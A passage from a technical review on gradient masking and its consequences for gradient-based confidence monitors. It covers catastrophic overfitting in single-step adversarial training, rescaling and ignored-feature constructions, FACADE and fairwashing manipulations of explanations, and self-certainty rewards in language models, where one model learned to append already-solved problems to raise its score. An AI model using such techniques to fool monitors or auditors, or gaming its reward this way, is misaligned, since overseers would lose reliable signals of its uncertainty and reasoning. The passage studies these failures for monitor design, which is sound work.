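| One-step loss as a share of the multi-step loss | 19% | 7% |
| Error, no attack | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Error, one-step examples from the network itself | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Error, one-step examples from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Error, a random step and then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Error, two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The initial similarity of 0.13 between the one-step and multi-step directions is low, but higher than the near-zero similarity expected of two random directions in a space this large. After adversarial training, the two directions had almost nothing in common. The gradient norm also rose by 70%, so the network had not simply become flat around its images.

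Examples made with the adversarially trained Inception v3 raised that network's error by less than five points, while those made with Inception v4 raised it by 14. Learning to resist one particular kind of example would not fully explain this gap, because training also made the network's examples weaker against other networks. Ordinary Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the examples made with ordinary Inception v3 and only 31.1% of those made with the adversarially trained version.

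A plot of the loss around an image showed sharp curvature close to the image, where the attack measures its gradient. Tramèr and colleagues therefore moved each image a short way in a random direction before computing the gradient. This raised the network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%, which was higher than when both steps followed the gradient. The effect was weaker in a second network, Inception ResNet v2, where two gradient steps caused slightly more error than the random start (41.6% against 37.5%).

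The random step repaired the attack, but the problem returned when networks were trained on the repaired attack. In a test on handwritten digits, a network trained this way for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) correctly classified over 90% of the repaired attack's examples, but 18.0% of those produced by PGD with 20 steps.

### A collapse within one epoch

These comparisons used finished networks, so they couldn't show when the gradients became misleading. Later researchers tracked this change during training and found that it could happen abruptly, which they call catastrophic overfitting.

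Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and a limit of 8 of 255 levels. At about epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured how well nearby gradients agreed, using the average of

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x,y),\,\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta,y)\big),$$

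where $\eta$ is a random change within the limit. Within one epoch this average fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

The one-step attack was a good test before the collapse, when the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) reports the same pattern in a larger network: the losses were nearly equal early in training and far apart later. By then, the loss had also stopped rising steadily as the one-step change grew, though it kept rising in a network trained on PGD examples. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) reports that the gap between the true loss and the gradient's straight-line prediction jumped at the moment of collapse. The paper's FGSM-trained network ended with 88.6% accuracy on unaltered images, 78.4% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

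Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters to see what changes inside it. Each filter slides over the image and responds to a small pattern. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies noise, and its weights and outgoing weights had grown much larger than those of the other three. Setting this filter to zero raised the agreement between nearby gradients from 0.08 to 0.71, roughly its level before the collapse.

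A filter can have this effect because it contributes to the gradient only where it is active. Suppose an image has 100 equally weighted patches, and the filter is active on 2 of them. If noise that a person could hardly see activates it on 50, including the original 2, the cosine between the gradients before and after the noise is $2/\sqrt{2\times 50} = 0.2$, so the gradient now points in a very different direction. In deep networks, however, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify particular filters responsible for the collapse.

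Training on two-step attacks also collapsed at larger limits, though *SORA* (2026) describes the problem as more common with a single step. Collapse does not always occur, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw none on ImageNet at limits of 2 or 4 levels. On CIFAR-10, starting FGSM from a random point raised the largest safe limit from 6 levels to 9, but at 10 the network's accuracy under PGD was again zero.

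Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that the main effect of the random start was to make the changes shorter on average, whereas researchers had credited it with making the examples more varied. When they removed the randomness and just reduced the step from 8 levels to 7, accuracy under PGD was 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. A gradient is a better guide over a short distance, and training was safer when it used the gradient to make smaller changes to the image.

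### Competing explanations

Large curvature explains why the one-step attack fails, but not why the curvature appears, or why so quickly. One proposal, which *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) summarises, is that training distorts the boundary between classes. FGSM always moves an image to the edge of the permitted range, so training may lower the loss there and let it rise at smaller distances. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) gives a similar account. However, training only on extreme examples is not enough to cause the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network on PGD examples that they had pushed to the extreme of the range for every colour value, and it kept 50.64% accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training.

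*ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, Saberi et al., 2021) attributes the suddenness of the collapse to gradient entries close to zero. FGSM discards the size of each entry, so a tiny entry that changes sign moves its colour value from one extreme to the other. The paper argues that many such reversals can cause a very large weight update. In its experiments, weight changes were unusually large in the same epoch as the collapse, and ignoring the smallest 35% of entries prevented the collapse. The timing doesn't show whether the large updates caused the collapse or resulted from it. The derivation also assumes that training is near a minimum of an objective in which the attack changes with the weights, but the actual updates treat the attack as fixed.

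Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) provide the strongest causal evidence in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, because they changed the data instead of only observing training. They added a pattern to each CIFAR-10 image that identified its class. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 4 or 6 levels, FGSM training did not collapse on the original images, but it did when the added pattern was about as strong as the attack. A much weaker pattern had little effect, and a much stronger one was enough for robust classification by itself.

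Networks trained on PGD examples combined the added pattern with the images' original content. FGSM training began the same way, and the curvature of the loss rose at first under both methods. It then levelled off under PGD but kept growing under FGSM, eventually to about 100 times the PGD value. After the collapse, the FGSM-trained network relied almost entirely on the pattern, and its accuracy on the original images fell. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed the overlap between pattern and image, the network did not need to combine them. The curvature stayed low and the collapse did not occur.

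Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that catastrophic overfitting is a shortcut. Combining easy and difficult features requires a more curved function, and the curvature incidentally weakens the attack. The weaker attack no longer forces the network to use the difficult features, so it returns to the easy ones. This could explain why the overfitting is sudden, because a weaker attack would also do less to limit further curvature. The added patterns are artificial, but the curvature rose in the same way when FGSM training collapsed on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

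*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely loses features shared between classes, which is consistent with a return to easier features. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor, a learned response to a particular trigger pattern. They propose that FGSM changes contain a weak pattern for each class and that the network develops a separate pathway that responds to it.

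In support of this, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty on patterns shared by the FGSM changes for one class. At a limit of 16 levels, final accuracy under a ten-step attack was 0.00% with the ordinary method and 33.99% with the penalty. They also found unusually large weights in the collapsed networks, and suppressing those weights prevented the collapse too. Still, the FGSM changes for different classes were harder to tell apart after the collapse than before it, so any class pattern can be only a small part of them.

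In the newest account, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) questions whether training favours the collapse at all. Pan saved an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches, together with a running average of its recent weights. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, and the cosine between the one-step and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Over the same interval, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%.

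Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from the averaged ones, which were still robust, to the collapsed ones, recomputing the attack along the way. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. The collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss. Pan concludes that the network drifts into this state because the loss doesn't rise enough to prevent it, rather than because the network finds a better minimum.

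If that is right, masking can appear without any reward for it. But the evidence for aimless drift is incomplete. Pan's theory assumes that the drift has no consistent direction, and Pan acknowledges that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, which these measurements used. In that training, the drift eventually moves the running average too, which suggests that something is pushing the weights in a consistent direction. The training also used strong label smoothing, under which even a perfect ten-class network has a loss of about 1.4, compared with 2.3 for uniform guessing. If the measured loss included that smoothing, a 7.5% change is less trivial than it sounds.

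Pan's finer measurements also show that agreement between the one-step and PGD directions declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. Robustness then disappeared image by image, starting mostly with those on which the correct class had the smallest lead. Meanwhile, accuracy under a weak three-step attack rose to 86% as performance under the ten-step attack collapsed, so a developer who checked only with the weak attack would have seen an improvement.

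The shortcut and drift accounts describe the same gradient failure but differ on what drives training towards it. The experiments with added patterns show that features of the data can create the conditions for a collapse, but not that every update near the collapse lowers the loss by weakening the attack. Pan's results make that stronger claim doubtful, but they don't rule out that training consistently pushes the model towards masking.

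### Consequences for confidence monitors

Gradient masking appeared in these networks even though they had an ordinary design, the training objective had no term for masking, and no gradient flowed through the attack. Blocking gradients through the score largely protected the detectors of Fel and colleagues, but the FGSM results suggest that it may not always do so.

A monitor that checked only for small gradients would have missed the masking in Inception v3. The average input gradient norm rose, so a monitor that treated a small norm as confidence would have shifted towards "uncertain". The masking therefore doesn't meet the earlier definition of hidden uncertainty, but it shows that a gradient can be uninformative without being small.

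FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, which may explain why the norm did not fall. Changing the gradient's direction can make the attack's examples easier, but shrinking every entry by the same factor has no effect on them. A penalty on the norm would instead push the model to shrink the gradient, and SOAR's first version did end up with vanishing gradients. By the same reasoning, monitors that compare gradient directions, such as Grad Detect and AURORA, would be more exposed to the kind of distortion seen in single-step training, though this extrapolates from a different kind of training.

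A large gradient norm may indicate a higher risk of collapse, although it doesn't show whether the gradient still points in a useful direction. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* divided CIFAR-10 into subsets by gradient norm and trained on each one. As the attack's step size grew, training collapsed first on the images with large gradient norms.

The one-step attack was almost as good as PGD for more than 20 epochs and then became useless within one, so testing it early in training would not have predicted the failure. Validating a monitor before training against it could miss the same kind of failure.

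A moderately stronger test would not always have helped either. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added their patterns to a set of larger photographs, the FGSM-trained networks also appeared robust to PGD, which was not used in training, but AutoAttack showed that they were not robust. In one of Pan's runs with a different single-step method, accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images stayed at 59% and the cosine between attack directions stayed at 0.85, but accuracy under AutoAttack on the test images was only 7.57%. Pan attributes this to memorisation of the validation images. Agreement between gradients can therefore also give false reassurance.

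The comparison with confidence monitors is limited because single-step training uses gradients to construct training examples, whereas a monitor uses them to estimate confidence. Single-step training rewards the network for classifying the constructed images correctly, so a misleading gradient helps only by making those images easier to classify. Training against a monitor would reward the network directly for the monitor's score. That could create stronger pressure to distort the gradient, but the easiest distortion might be a different one, such as saturation.

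These studies also measured input gradients and did not test whether parameter gradients became misleading. They showed that the networks were vulnerable to deliberate changes, not that they lacked knowledge about ordinary inputs. Accuracy on unaltered images often rose during the collapse, and nobody checked whether the networks had become overconfident on the images they still got wrong. Like a deployed monitor, the Inception attack needed no correct label, because it chose its target class from the network's own output, although the training loss still used the correct label.

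Pan describes something closer to a gradient penalty, a term that compares the network's outputs at the start and end of the attack's single step. According to Pan, this term rewards the network for making its outputs flat along the direction the attack uses, which destroys its robustness. But the run Pan lists for this setup kept 49.85% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the recommended method's average of 50.45%. The mechanism Pan proposes is plausible, but this result doesn't demonstrate it.

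## Can gradients change while every answer stays the same?

Overconfidence changes a network's output probabilities, and single-step training changed which images the networks misclassified. Comparing a network's outputs before and after training would reveal either change. But gradients can also change while a network's answers and stated confidence stay the same. Its accuracy and calibration are then unchanged too, so any shift in a monitor's score towards "confident" counts as hidden uncertainty.

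### Rescaling the weights

Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying its input by a positive number therefore multiplies its output by the same number. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) uses this property to show that one function can have very different gradients. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's by $\alpha$ leaves the network's function unchanged, but makes the first layer's gradient $\alpha$ times smaller and the next layer's $\alpha$ times larger.

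Suppose the cat classifier passes its score through a ReLU and then multiplies it by a second weight of 1. For the picture $(3,1)$, the logit is still 2. With the predicted class as the target, the gradient norm is 0.377 for the first layer and 0.238 for the second. If we divide the first layer's weights by 10 and multiply the second weight by 10, the logit stays at 2, but the norms become 3.77 and 0.024. A monitor that used only the last layer would measure a gradient ten times smaller.

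A monitor that used both layers would measure a larger gradient, because the total norm rises from 0.446 to 3.77. In this example, rescaling can raise the total norm without limit but can't lower it below 0.424, because one layer's gradient grows as the other's shrinks.

A constant factor does not hide particular inputs, because it multiplies the last-layer gradient by the same amount for every input. The inputs keep their order, so AUROC stays the same. An old threshold would stop working, but one refitted on normal inputs would give the same decisions. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a detector that records the gradient norm of each layer separately and fits a Gaussian to the logarithm of each norm. Rescaling a layer shifts the logarithm of its gradient norm by the same amount for every input,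 and refitting the mean cancels the shift.

Rescaling the layers can change which inputs have the larger gradient norm when the norm is taken over the whole network. Suppose one input has squared gradient norms of 1 in the first layer and 4 in the second, and another has 2 in each. The first input has the larger total, 5 against 4. Halving the first layer's weights and doubling the second's changes the totals to 5 and 8.5, so the second input now has the larger total.

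It also fails when the factor differs between neurons, and *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) notes that each hidden neuron can be rescaled independently. Suppose a familiar picture produces the last-layer features $(8, 2)$ and an unfamiliar one produces $(1, 4)$, with outputs equally far from uniform. GradNorm multiplies that distance by the sum of the features, which is 10 for the familiar picture and 5 for the unfamiliar one. Making the second feature five times larger and its outgoing weights five times smaller changes the sums to 18 and 21. GradNorm then scores the unfamiliar picture as more familiar, although neither output has changed.

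### How much rescaling matters in trained networks

*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) measured the effect on a related estimate of uncertainty. The Laplace approximation estimates a covariance for the weights, which describes how loosely the data determine them, from the curvature of the training loss and a starting assumption that treats all weights alike. It then combines this covariance with the gradients of the outputs, much as in the formula $g^\top\Sigma g$ that Grünefeld and colleagues simplified.

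Pal and Rai trained one network to classify small pictures of clothing and made 20 copies, randomly rescaling each hidden neuron. The copies' logits agreed to within about 0.00001, but after the Laplace approximation adjusted the predictions for uncertainty, the probabilities differed between copies by as much as 0.26. This happens because the approximation's starting assumption about the weights, unlike the curvature, does not adapt to their new scale. Grünefeld and colleagues' assumption that all weights are equally uncertain does not adapt either.

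Rescaling can also affect the choice between finished models. Pal and Rai compared two networks using a standard score computed from the same approximation. The smaller network normally scored better. When they rescaled it strongly and the larger one only slightly, the ranking reversed in all 400 comparisons, even though neither network's predictions had changed.

Before estimating uncertainty, their remedy converts every network to a standard form by fixing the balance between each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. After this conversion, the 20 copies gave the same probabilities to about six decimal places. The larger image classifiers they tested were already close to the standard form after ordinary training. Artificially rescaling a 50-layer classifier lowered its average adjusted confidence from 0.81 to 0.56, so the weakness was present even though ordinary training had not triggered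 it. Those classifiers also contain normalisation layers, which remove part of the freedom to rescale. Language models have a comparable freedom to rescale in their attention layers, where two consecutive weight matrices (value and output) are separated only by a weighted average.

### Weighting the gradient by Fisher information

A norm can correct for the scale of each weight by using the Fisher information matrix $F$, which is the average of $gg^\top$ over examples drawn from the model itself. Dauncey and colleagues define the size of a gradient $g$ as

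$$\|g\|_F^2=g^\top F^{-1}g .$$

For a single weight with a gradient of 0.6 and a Fisher value of 0.09, the squared gradient divided by the Fisher value is $0.36/0.09=4$. Making the weight ten times larger without changing the function reduces the gradient to 0.06 and the Fisher value to 0.0009, so the ratio is still $0.0036/0.0009=4$.

The full matrix is too large for real networks. Dauncey and colleagues calculated that storing it for a model with 44 million weights would take about 7,700 terabytes, so they used one number per layer instead. These numbers correct for rescaling whole layers but not for rescaling single neurons.

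The matrix also often has no inverse, because large networks have many combinations of weights that don't affect the output. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, note that in practice people add a small constant to the diagonal. They show that the measure can still be consistent if the constant is converted along with the weights, but a monitor that adds the same constant each time is no longer protected against rescaling. With a constant of 0.01, the size in the single-weight example falls from 3.6 to 0.33 after rescaling.

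### A feature that the last layer ignores

Rescaling moves gradient from one layer to another. A network can also enlarge its last-layer gradient by adding a feature that doesn't affect its outputs.

Suppose the last layer receives an extra feature of size $k$, and all the weights connecting it to the logits are zero. The feature can't affect any logit, so the probabilities stay the same, and so does $V$, their distance from uniform. But GradNorm's other factor $U$, the total size of the features, rises by $k$. The zero weights still have nonzero gradients because raising any of them would make the feature affect the logits.

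In the earlier three-class example, the probabilities $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ with $U=10$ gave a GradNorm score of 3.33. Adding an ignored feature of size 28.8 raises $U$ to 38.8 and the score to $38.8/3=12.93$, exactly the score of the confident output $(0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$ with the original features.

The squared-gradient estimate moves the other way. For the predicted class $c$ and the last layer's weights $W$, it is

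$$\|\nabla_W\,p_c\|^2=\|h\|^2\,p_c^2\Big[(1-p_c)^2+\sum_{j\ne c}p_j^2\Big],$$

where $\|h\|^2$ is the sum of the squared features. The ignored feature raises $\|h\|^2$ and leaves everything else alone. Because its outgoing weights are zero, it adds nothing to the gradients of earlier layers. The table assumes that the original network has ten features, each equal to 1.

| Network | Probabilities | GradNorm (high means confident) | Squared gradient (high means uncertain) |
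|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 3.33 | 0.95 |
| With ignored feature | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 12.93 | 79.7 |
| Overconfident | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 12.93 | 0.006 |

The ignored feature makes the network appear more confident under GradNorm but far more uncertain under the squared-gradient estimate, whereas overconfidence makes it appear more confident under both. If its answers stay the same, a network can make the squared-gradient estimate misleadingly low only by removing features that its logits already ignore, and the features it uses limit how far the estimate can fall this way.

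Any combination of features that the last layer maps to zero works as well as a separate neuron. A network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes has at least 1,048 independent such combinations.

This derivation shows that such a network exists, but no published experiment appears to have trained one. If developers rewarded a high GradNorm score, the task loss would not counteract the change, because an ignored feature, unlike overconfidence, does not increase that loss. Only any general penalty on large weights would discourage it.

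A feature with the same value on every image would also make GradNorm a worse detector. The score becomes $(U+k)V/(CT)$, and as $k$ grows, the ranking of images approaches the ranking by $V$ alone. In the ImageNet tests by Huang and colleagues, $V$ alone did much worse than the full score, so a large enough constant feature would remove the full score's advantage. A feature that grew mainly on unfamiliar images could harm detection more, but the network would have to detect which images were unfamiliar.

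### The FACADE study

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) built language classifiers whose input gradients had almost nothing to do with their predictions. They studied explanations rather than confidence. Auditors often measure how strongly the loss responds to each word to find out which words a classifier relied on. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether a developer could mislead such an auditor without changing the classifier's behaviour.

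"Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable" trained a small second network, called a FACADE, to have large gradients on chosen words and predictions as close to uniform as possible. The FACADE's outputs were then added to those of the real classifier. An almost uniform prediction raises every class about equally, so the answer still comes from the real classifier. But the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and the FACADE's were much larger, so the combined gradient came mostly from the FACADE.

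A nearly constant function can have large gradients if it changes quickly over tiny distances. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000u)$ to an output changes it by at most 0.01, but the added term's slope reaches 10.

To make the second network harder to notice, Wang and colleagues merged the two layer by layer into one larger network, with zeros in place of the weights that would connect them. The real classifiers were versions of BERT, a widely used language network, and the merged network had the same dimensions as the standard larger version of BERT. In preliminary tests, shuffling the rows and columns and adding slight noise to the zeros did not affect the results, but Wang and colleagues did not study concealment further.

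The classifier was tested on four tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, deciding whether one sentence followed from another, answering questions about a passage, and telling from a biography whether someone was a surgeon or a physician. In one version, the FACADE made the first word of the text look important. The table gives accuracy and the share of cases in which the first word ranked as most important, before and after merging.

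| Task | Accuracy | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.7% → 92.8% | 8.3% → 99.5% | 7.9% → 98.3% | 2.2% → 2.8% |
| Sentence pairs | 90.7% → 90.5% | 0.6% → 98.3% | 1.1% → 97.1% | 0.3% → 2.5% |
| Questions (exact match) | 77.0% → 77.0% | 0.5% → 49.0% | 0.4% → 62.7% | 5.6% → 5.6% |
| Biographies | 95.9% → 95.5% | 5.8% → 97.4% | 6.4% → 87.9% | 1.0% → 2.9% |

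A second version shifted the gradients toward stop words, common words such as "the" and "of". Exact matches on question answering fell from 77.0% to 73.4%, while scores on the other tasks fell by at most half a point. The merged networks gave the same prediction as the originals for 99% of film reviews and 98% of sentence pairs.

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input, did not help here. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. That sum depends on how much the output changes over the whole path, so small, rapid ripples mostly cancel out.

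Wang and colleagues weakened this defence by first training the real classifier with an ordinary gradient penalty, which made its input gradients small and its reasoning easier to hide. On film reviews, Integrated Gradients then picked the first word in 47.8% of cases, and accuracy was 92.4%. On sentence pairs, it still picked the first word in only 5.6% of cases.

Two other analysis methods also worked less well. Input reduction repeatedly removes the least important word until the prediction is about to change, so the remaining words should be the ones that matter. In film reviews, stop words rose from 21.7% of the remaining words before merging to 61.5% afterwards, but in question answering they rose only from 24.2% to 28.1%. HotFlip looks for words whose replacement changes the answer. With the first-word FACADE, it usually wasted one replacement on the first word. With the stop-word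 version, it tried the stop words first and became almost useless for analysis.

Wang and colleagues had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the biography classifier's training data, so it relied on gender. In the original network, the plain gradient gave pronouns such as "he" and "her" 15% more importance than the average word. After merging, it gave them 56% less than the average, which hid the bias, though Integrated Gradients still revealed it. The FACADE in this test came from the film-review task, which shows that a developer could reuse one across classifiers.

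The construction is less useful for hiding uncertainty than for hiding bias. A FACADE has its own weights, so it adds parameter gradients while leaving the real network's almost unchanged, and the total norm can only rise. The higher norm would count as confidence under GradNorm, where the FACADE's features act much like the ignored feature, but as uncertainty under the squared-gradient estimate. Both networks share the same input, however, so a FACADE could in principle cancel the real network's input gradient, though Wang and colleagues didn't try this.

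### Why one network can have misleading gradients

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) produced misleading gradients by continuing to train a single network. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, they added the explanation to the training objective of three standard image classifiers. The maps meant to show which pixels mattered became misleading without hurting accuracy. The effect held across the whole validation set and carried over to explanation methods that the training had not targeted.

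*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) explains why this is possible. Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible pixel patterns, like a thin sheet in a space with thousands of dimensions. Training determines the network's output on the sheet and therefore how the output changes along it. But training does little to determine how the output changes in directions that leave the sheet, and most directions do.

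They illustrate this with a bank that decides on loans from an applicant's gender and income, using weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Gender clearly dominates the gradient. The bank then adds the applicant's tax as a third input. If tax is always 40% of income, then $0.4\times\text{income}-\text{tax}$ is zero for every real applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and $-1000$ for tax, so the gradient now makes it look as if only money matters.

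Their theorem extends this to curved sheets and any smooth classifier. If realistic inputs have $d$ dimensions and the full input space has $D$, another classifier exists that agrees with the first on every realistic input but has a gradient that matches almost any chosen target. With suitable scaling, the mean squared mismatch is at most $d/D$. If photographs with 3,072 colour values varied in only 30 independent ways, that limit would be about 0.01.

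For a confidence monitor, the relevant target is a gradient of zero. By this argument, a network could remove most of its input gradient, except the part along the sheet of realistic inputs, without changing any output on those inputs. The gradient at the data would not show whether the network had actually become less sensitive to unrealistic inputs or only had a masked gradient. The theorem concerns input gradients, so it doesn't show that parameter gradients can be changed as freely.

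Anders and colleagues then trained real networks to do this on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. One term in the training objective kept the outputs close to the original network's, and another pulled the explanation towards a picture of the number 42. On test images the explanations closely resembled the target, with a structural similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

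One manipulated network also distorted the results of Integrated Gradients, which had resisted the FACADE. This is probably because Integrated Gradients follows a path that starts from an artificial input and crosses regions without realistic images, where the new network could differ from the old one. The FACADE, by contrast, changed the output very little anywhere.

As a defence, Anders and colleagues kept only the part of the gradient that runs along the sheet. The explanations of the original and manipulated networks then looked similar, and this part of the gradient was considerably harder to manipulate, even when the training targeted it directly. But the sheet has to be estimated from data, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10.

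Later work extended the attacks to other methods and networks. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) used the same kind of two-part objective against methods that try to show what individual parts of a network respond to. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports that an attacker can steer explanation maps for CLIP, a network that matches images with text, towards a chosen result without changing its predictions.

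Small changes to the input can also change an unmodified network's gradient while barely changing its output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that a ReLU network's output consists of many flat pieces joined at their edges. The gradient is constant on each piece but can change abruptly when the input crosses an edge.

### Which of these changes training can find

Dinh and colleagues' rescaling, the ignored feature and the bank's extra input are all built by hand. They don't reduce accuracy, but nothing in ordinary training favours them. The task loss is the same for every rescaled version of a network, so its gradient never points towards a particular version. A monitor's score can differ between versions, so adding it to the loss would push the network towards rescaling, and the task loss would not counteract this.

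The FACADE was only partly learned. Gradient descent found its misleading gradients, but Wang and colleagues merged the networks by hand. When they tried to train a single language classifier to have misleading gradients from start to finish, its accuracy fell noticeably in preliminary experiments. The image classifiers of Heo and colleagues and of Anders and colleagues are the strongest evidence that a network can learn misleading gradients, because gradient descent changed a single realistic network with little or no loss of accuracy. Both groups started from trained networks, which may be easier than learning the task and the misleading gradients together.

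Anders and colleagues used an objective with almost the same form as a loss that includes a gradient monitor. Both have a term for the outputs and a term computed from the network's own gradients, and training differentiates through both terms. But the researchers specified the misleading gradient they wanted and kept the outputs the same. A developer training against a monitor would reward only the monitor's score and let the outputs change, so the network could also improve its score by becoming overconfident or by learning more.

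## What happens when language models are rewarded for confidence?

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models by rewarding them for confidence in their own answers. Anders and colleagues changed their image classifiers' gradients while keeping the outputs the same, but training could also change these language models' answers. The models could raise their confidence score by learning more, by becoming overconfident, or by producing text that scores well for some other reason.

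Rewarding confidence was meant to save money by removing the need for the reference answers or tests that reinforcement learning for mathematics or programming usually requires. The approach assumes that a model is more confident when it is right, which is often true before training starts.

Most of these methods reward a score computed from the output probabilities. Vigor instead rewards a small parameter-gradient norm, so it is a rare case of training a model against a gradient-based score. The norm was intended as a reward and wasn't studied as a monitor.

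### Self-certainty and its link to GradNorm

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the tokens of an answer:

$$\text{self-certainty}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D(u\,\|\,p_t).$$

Here $T$ is the answer's length and $p_t$ is the next-token distribution at position $t$. $D$ is the divergence from the uniform distribution $u$ that Huang and colleagues differentiate to get GradNorm.

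With a vocabulary of three tokens, the distribution $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ has a self-certainty of 0.07, and $(0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$ has a self-certainty of 1.98. Doubling the logits that produce the first distribution raises its self-certainty to 0.27 without changing which token is most likely. Overconfidence can therefore raise self-certainty, just as it raises GradNorm.

The self-certainty experiments are the closest evidence on GradNorm because both scores use the same divergence, but none of the experiments measured GradNorm, and the two scores can behave differently. Last-layer GradNorm is the total size of the features multiplied by $V/C$, where $V$ is the distance of the output from uniform and $C$ is now the size of the vocabulary. With 150,000 tokens, $V/C$ reaches its maximum of 1.99999 when one token has all the probability, and it is still 1.99987 when ten tokens share it equally. In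 a language model, last-layer GradNorm would therefore depend almost entirely on the size of the features. Self-certainty has no maximum, because it keeps rising as unlikely tokens become less likely.

### The early success of Intuitor

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, a training method that uses self-certainty as its only reward. The model writes seven answers to each mathematics problem, and Intuitor measures how many standard deviations each answer's self-certainty is above or below the group's average. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely, while a penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

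The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, after training on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. GSM8K and MATH500 test mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and CRUXEval tests whether a model can predict a program's output.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
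| Correct final answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Self-certainty did nearly as well as correct answers on mathematics and better on the programming tests, although the training included no programming.

Some of the gains came from learning to answer in a usable form. A smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but at first it mostly produced repetitive nonsense when given chat-style prompts. A model that starts to write coherent solutions can become more confident and more accurate without learning new mathematics.

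Zhao and colleagues also tried using self-certainty directly as a loss, so that gradients flowed through the score. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, while Intuitor remained stable in the same comparison. This is probably because Intuitor only compares answers within a group. If a change raises the scores of all seven answers equally, subtracting the average cancels it, so scaling up all the logits brings little reward, whereas direct optimisation rewards it in full. Similarly, Fel and colleagues found that activation-based detectors were more reliable when no gradient passed through their scores.

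The choice of scoring model also mattered. When a frozen copy of the original model scored the answers, the trained model learned within about 100 updates to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. This raised the score, but the answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the model being trained scored its own answers, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that keeping the scorer up to date prevents such exploitation.

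In these runs, self-certainty also remained informative. On MATH500, the Intuitor-trained model was more confident overall than the original, but its self-certainty separated right answers from wrong ones better than the self-certainty of a model trained on correct answers did. A monitor that kept its threshold from before training would have accepted too many answers, but one that only ranked answers by self-certainty would still have worked.

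### Rising certainty and falling accuracy

The stability did not carry over to other models and settings. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Intuitor on three models. Accuracy improved early in each run and later declined. With Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on held-out MATH problems was 73.43% at step 30 and zero at step 80, while average self-certainty in the training batches rose from 55.03 to 61.54. Accuracy also fell to zero with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where self-certainty rose from 33.29 to 35.98 between steps 20 and 40. In both runs the model scored its own answers with its current weights, so an up-to-date scorer was not enough to prevent the collapse.

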